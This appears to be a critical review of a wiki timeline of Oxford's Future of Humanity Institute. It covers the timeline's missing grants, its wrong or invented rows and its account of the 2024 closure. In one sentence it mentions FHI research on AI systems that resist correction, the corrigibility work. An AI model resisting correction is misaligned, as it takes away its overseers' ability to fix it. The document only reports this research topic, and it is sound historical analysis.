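Under the timeline's inclusion criteria, every donation over about $10,000 belongs in the table. All six missing Open Philanthropy grants qualify, since the smallest is three times that size. The March 2018 version included both grants that Open Philanthropy had made by then, and the other six came later, so Rice is not to blame for the omission. Whoever extended the table in 2024 added papers, talks and programmes from 2018 onwards but no donations, although the page links to Naik's database of gifts to FHI.

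Read alone, the rows in this category give a very misleading picture of FHI's growth. The institute appears to have relied on small private gifts until 2014, won several large grants between 2015 and 2017, and then received nothing for its last six and a half years. The European Research Council looks about as important as Open Philanthropy. The Martin School and Amlin, which together provided more than three-quarters of the core funding before 2017, are missing because their rows are in other categories.

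FHI's biggest expansion came after the timeline's last financial row. The 2018 award was worth up to £4.4 million a year if spread evenly over three years, more than four times FHI's total income in early 2017. Sandberg says the institute peaked at around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. He also says it had been unable to spend a large part of its biggest award, though a reader who saw only the financial rows might think FHI closed because it ran out of money.

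## The last years and the closure, 2015–2024

### Growth after *Superintelligence*

FHI grew quickly after the success of *Superintelligence*, and the timeline covers that growth fairly well until 2017. Four researchers arrived in 2015. Owain Evans came to work on how an AI could learn what people want, and Feng Zhou joined the project with the insurer Amlin. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Simon Beard stayed until 2016. William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves joined in June 2016 to start a programme on the philosophical foundations of effective altruism. Piers Millett, FHI's first specialist in biotechnology policy, followed in August. Within a year FHI had co-hosted a workshop on new developments in biological engineering and announced three papers on biosecurity.

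The rows also list a different kind of AI work. *Corrigibility* (2015), which Stuart Armstrong co-wrote, is about how to design an AI that does not resist correction. Evans's *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015) is about inferring what people want from behaviour distorted by limited time or knowledge. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a way of training an AI in which a person steps in to prevent dangerous actions. Sandberg explains that FHI's researchers began to publish at AI conferences because people who built AI systems doubted there was any real science in AI safety.

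These rows partly answer Rice's question about whether FHI took up machine learning after it hired Evans. The first papers of this kind date from the year he arrived. Ough counts FHI's researchers among the first to do experiments on AI alignment. One of them, Jan Leike, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method every major developer came to use for training language models on people's judgments of their answers.

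AI policy was the other area of growth. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (May 2017) reported a survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people at various tasks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), which FHI wrote with OpenAI and others, forecast how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI in the near future. Sandberg explains that FHI did this work because a technical solution to AI safety would not be enough, since somebody would still have to make sure developers used it. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up GovAI, which became FHI's largest team.

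Timelines Wiki lists the launch of GovAI twice, in October–December 2017 and in February 2018. There was one launch, and 2017, the year Sandberg gives, is the better date. The source for the second row is an announcement that the Internet Archive saved on 25 February 2018. "February" may be only the month of the snapshot, or FHI may have announced the programme some months after starting it.

The timeline dates the start of the Research Scholars Programme to 29 June 2018. FHI had plenty of job applicants, but Sandberg recalls that many were too absorbed in narrow topics to connect their work with anyone else's. The programme, under Owen Cotton-Barratt, let young researchers spend two years at the institute learning to make those connections. FHI also began funding doctoral students at Oxford that year, in subjects from law to zoology, but the timeline does not list that scheme.

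The earlier rows contain one bad mistake. The row for 26 January 2016 concerns *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg about the danger that one person in a group will act alone when the rest would not. The description opens by calling the paper *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the title of Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 paper.

### Fewer rows for a larger institute

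The timeline has 17 rows for 2017, 10 for 2018, 7 for 2019 and 1 for 2020. For most of that time the institute was growing towards its peak of about 40 staff. Sandberg's report includes a floor plan from October 2019, when FHI's offices were most crowded.

Even the figure for 2018 is too high, since only five of the ten rows record new events at FHI. Two are articles for people who want to donate to AI safety, with no stated FHI author. The other three return to subjects that already have a row in 2017: GovAI's launch, the survey of AI researchers, and a paper on why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

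Some kinds of event stop earlier still. The last staff row is Millett's, from August 2016, so the table lists no new staff for the years when FHI grew to its largest size. The last annual review in the table appeared in January 2017, and the last workshop took place that February. Rice was adding material until March 2018, so later editors are not responsible for all of these gaps. Dafoe, for example, has no staff row, although he joined in 2017 and the timeline names him as GovAI's co-director.

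Comparing the chronology with the Future of Humanity Institute's own list of key papers measures the gap better than counting its rows.

| Years | Papers on FHI's list | Of these, in the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 9 | 6 |
| 2018–2019 | 8 | 5 |
| 2020–2023 | 18 | 3 |

The years are those FHI gives; the timeline sometimes uses the date of an earlier draft, as with Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. FHI selected the works on the list when it closed, and the selection may favour recent work. Still, the timeline is roughly as complete for 2018–2019 as for the previous three years, but it omits most of the works FHI listed for later years.

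The most surprising omission is Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020. According to Sandberg, it was the first book on existential risk for a wide readership, and the British prime minister quoted Ord in a 2021 speech to the United Nations. The book easily qualifies for a row under the timeline's rule on publications.

The chronology also omits FHI's response to the pandemic. Its biosecurity researchers noticed the outbreak early and warned their colleagues to prepare to work from home. Others set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which gave officials in several governments custom analysis and reached 10,000 users a day. In 2021 FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. It also started a programme on digital minds, led by Robert Long, which examined what it would mean for ethics and policy if AI systems could have feelings.

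The "Big picture" table has no entry for 2016–2020, the years of FHI's greatest growth. Its entry for 2021–2024 is called "AI Governance, Pandemic Research, and Closure", but the first two parts of that title fit the missing years at least as well, since the pandemic work began early in 2020 and GovAI left in September 2021.

### The last twelve rows

Only twelve rows cover the time from the start of 2020 to the closure, few enough to check them all.

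| Date in the timeline | Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2020 | Paper ranking governments' COVID-19 measures | No evident link with FHI |
| 27 August 2021 | "Quantitative National Risk Reports" | Wrong title and subject |
| September 2021 | GovAI becomes independent | Correct |
| June 2022 | FHI takes part in a machine learning conference | Too vague to check |
| September 2022 | FHI expands the Research Scholars Programme | Very unlikely |
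| January 2023 | Bostrom apologises for an old email | Correct |
| 15 August 2023 | Sandberg's *The Lifespan of Civilizations* | Correct author and year |
| 28 August 2023 | *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* | Correct year, lead author missing |
| 5 September 2023 | *Truthful AI* | Two years late, lead author missing |
| January 2024 | Sandberg's Final Report | Three months early |
| January 2024 | Sandberg's blog post about the closure | Probably too early |
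| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes | Correct date, doubtful reasons |

The COVID-19 paper appeared in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. None of the four authors named in the row appears elsewhere in the timeline or on FHI's list of key papers. That list includes a paper on a similar subject, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (2021), by Jan Brauner and others, and an editor may have confused the two. FHI's list is selective, so an unlisted paper could still be connected with FHI, but the row gives no reason to think this one is. If it isn't, the timeline has nothing about FHI for 2020.

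The 2021 row has a more serious error. It describes a report on methods for assessing risks to a country, such as pandemics and AI misalignment, but the Future of Humanity Institute's archive has no such report. The archive lists Eric Drexler's *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* as the third technical report of that year. QNR stands for "quasilinguistic neural representation", a language-like code for neural networks. Whoever wrote the row seems to have guessed what the abbreviation meant and described a report to match.

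The rows on *Truthful AI* and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* have a different fault. Both name only Sandberg, but FHI's list gives Evans as the first author of *Truthful AI*, which it dates to 2021, and Patrick Butlin as the first author of *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. Five consecutive rows, from August 2023 to January 2024, are about Sandberg's work or supposed work, so an editor was probably going through search results for his name. The timeline omits a widely used test of whether language models give true answers, which Evans produced with two of the research scholars and which would have made a good row for these years.

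The January date for Sandberg's Final Report probably comes from Oxford's repository entry, which gives the publication date as 1 January 2024, probably the default when only the year is entered. The report was deposited on 12 April, and the Oxford Times gave that as the publication date. The report describes the closure on 16 April in the past tense, so Sandberg either wrote that sentence in advance or replaced the file. January is also an unlikely date for Sandberg's blog post, which looks back on the closure, although the staff already knew in January that their contracts were ending.

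According to the row for September 2022, FHI expanded the Research Scholars Programme with special tracks in AI governance, biosecurity and macrostrategy. This conflicts with almost everything else known about that year. Ough writes that the hiring freeze of late 2020 meant no new research scholars. Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the programme, resigned in August 2021, and the AI governance team left a month later. By June 2022 the institute's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. Negotiation occasionally eased the freeze, so FHI might have taken on a scholar or two, but new tracks would have needed many more. The row's only source is a copy of the programme's web page that the Internet Archive saved on 15 September 2022. An editor probably mistook a description of the existing programme for an announcement and used the date of the copy as the date of the expansion.

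### The freeze and the closure

The timeline covers the closure in one row, which gives the right date and attributes the closure to "administrative disagreements and controversies surrounding its research direction and affiliations". It leaves out two earlier decisions. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

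Early press reports repeat this sequence without independently confirming it. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the closing statement, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* relies on Sandberg's report. Ough's article is better evidence because he interviewed former staff and put questions to the University. He dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the University, not the Faculty. He doesn't mention the decision on contracts, so FHI is our only source for it.

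The institute shrank steadily after 2020. According to Sandberg, GovAI left Oxford to escape the Faculty's restrictions. Many junior researchers found work elsewhere. Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022, and the Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. Lewis Hammond, a researcher there at the time, told Ough that FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death".

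Sandberg calls what happened a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best-known example is a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the University had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led the COVID-19 forecasting, was offered philanthropic money to extend the forecasts worldwide and warn of a second wave. The University found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a longer version of the story, adds Kulveit's own rather mild explanation that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis.

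The University has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review. The spokesperson also acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" to its field. In another statement, the University called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers but again gave no reason. Ough sent the University detailed questions and received the first statement in reply. The chair of the Faculty chose not to comment. Several staff said relations got worse when the chair arrived in 2018.

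The evidence comes mostly from FHI's side. Sandberg had spent eighteen years at FHI and lost his post when it closed, and most of the people Ough spoke to had also worked there. The Faculty's side has to come largely from what they concede.

Former FHI staff concede that the institute was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the University's email system. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the bill. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom as a thinker but wrote that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University. The letter reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thinks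 it set FHI back by about a year. According to The Decoder, Sandberg acknowledges in his report that FHI should have invested more in university politics and in its relationship with the Faculty. These admissions are more credible than the same people's complaints, since nobody at FHI had anything to gain by making them.

There was also a structural problem that more tact might not have solved. FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and change subjects often, but the Faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another after forty years. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on large questions about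 the future but which Ough describes as more conventional academically, was still part of the Faculty in late 2024. This suggests that the Faculty objected more to how FHI worked than to what it studied.

### The old email

The timeline's "Big picture" table gives a simpler explanation, "a controversy involving Nick Bostrom, which leads to its closure in April 2024". The controversy was over an email Bostrom sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He claimed in it that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racist slur to describe how readers would take such a statement. On 9 January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to publish the email, Bostrom released it himself with an apology, in which he repudiated the email and called it disgusting. Some FHI staff and others criticized the apology too, partly because he said that whether genes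 contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise.

The University suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and regarded his apology as sincere. He then returned to his duties.

The main problem with the timeline's explanation is that the freeze began more than two years before the email became public, and the institute had already lost much of its staff by the summer of 2022. Bostrom also told Ough that the University said it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and that it said no when he asked whether the email had played any part. Bostrom is not a neutral witness on that point, but Oxford has not contradicted him.

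The email probably weakened FHI's position, but the evidence doesn't support the timeline's claim that it led to the closure. The suspension left FHI without its director for about seven months when its future was already in doubt, and the University would not discuss that future with his staff because it considered this a matter for the director. The decision on contracts came within months of his return. The email also affected how people saw the institute. Cherwell, the student newspaper, headlined its report on the closure *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, although the explanations it quotes from Bostrom and Sandberg are about administration.

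During these last years the senior staff looked for ways to save the institute. They considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the University altogether, or hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, and some of them suspect that the Faculty of Philosophy blocked it. None of this worked, partly because they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. In March 2024 a University IT worker came to Hammond's desk and told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer.
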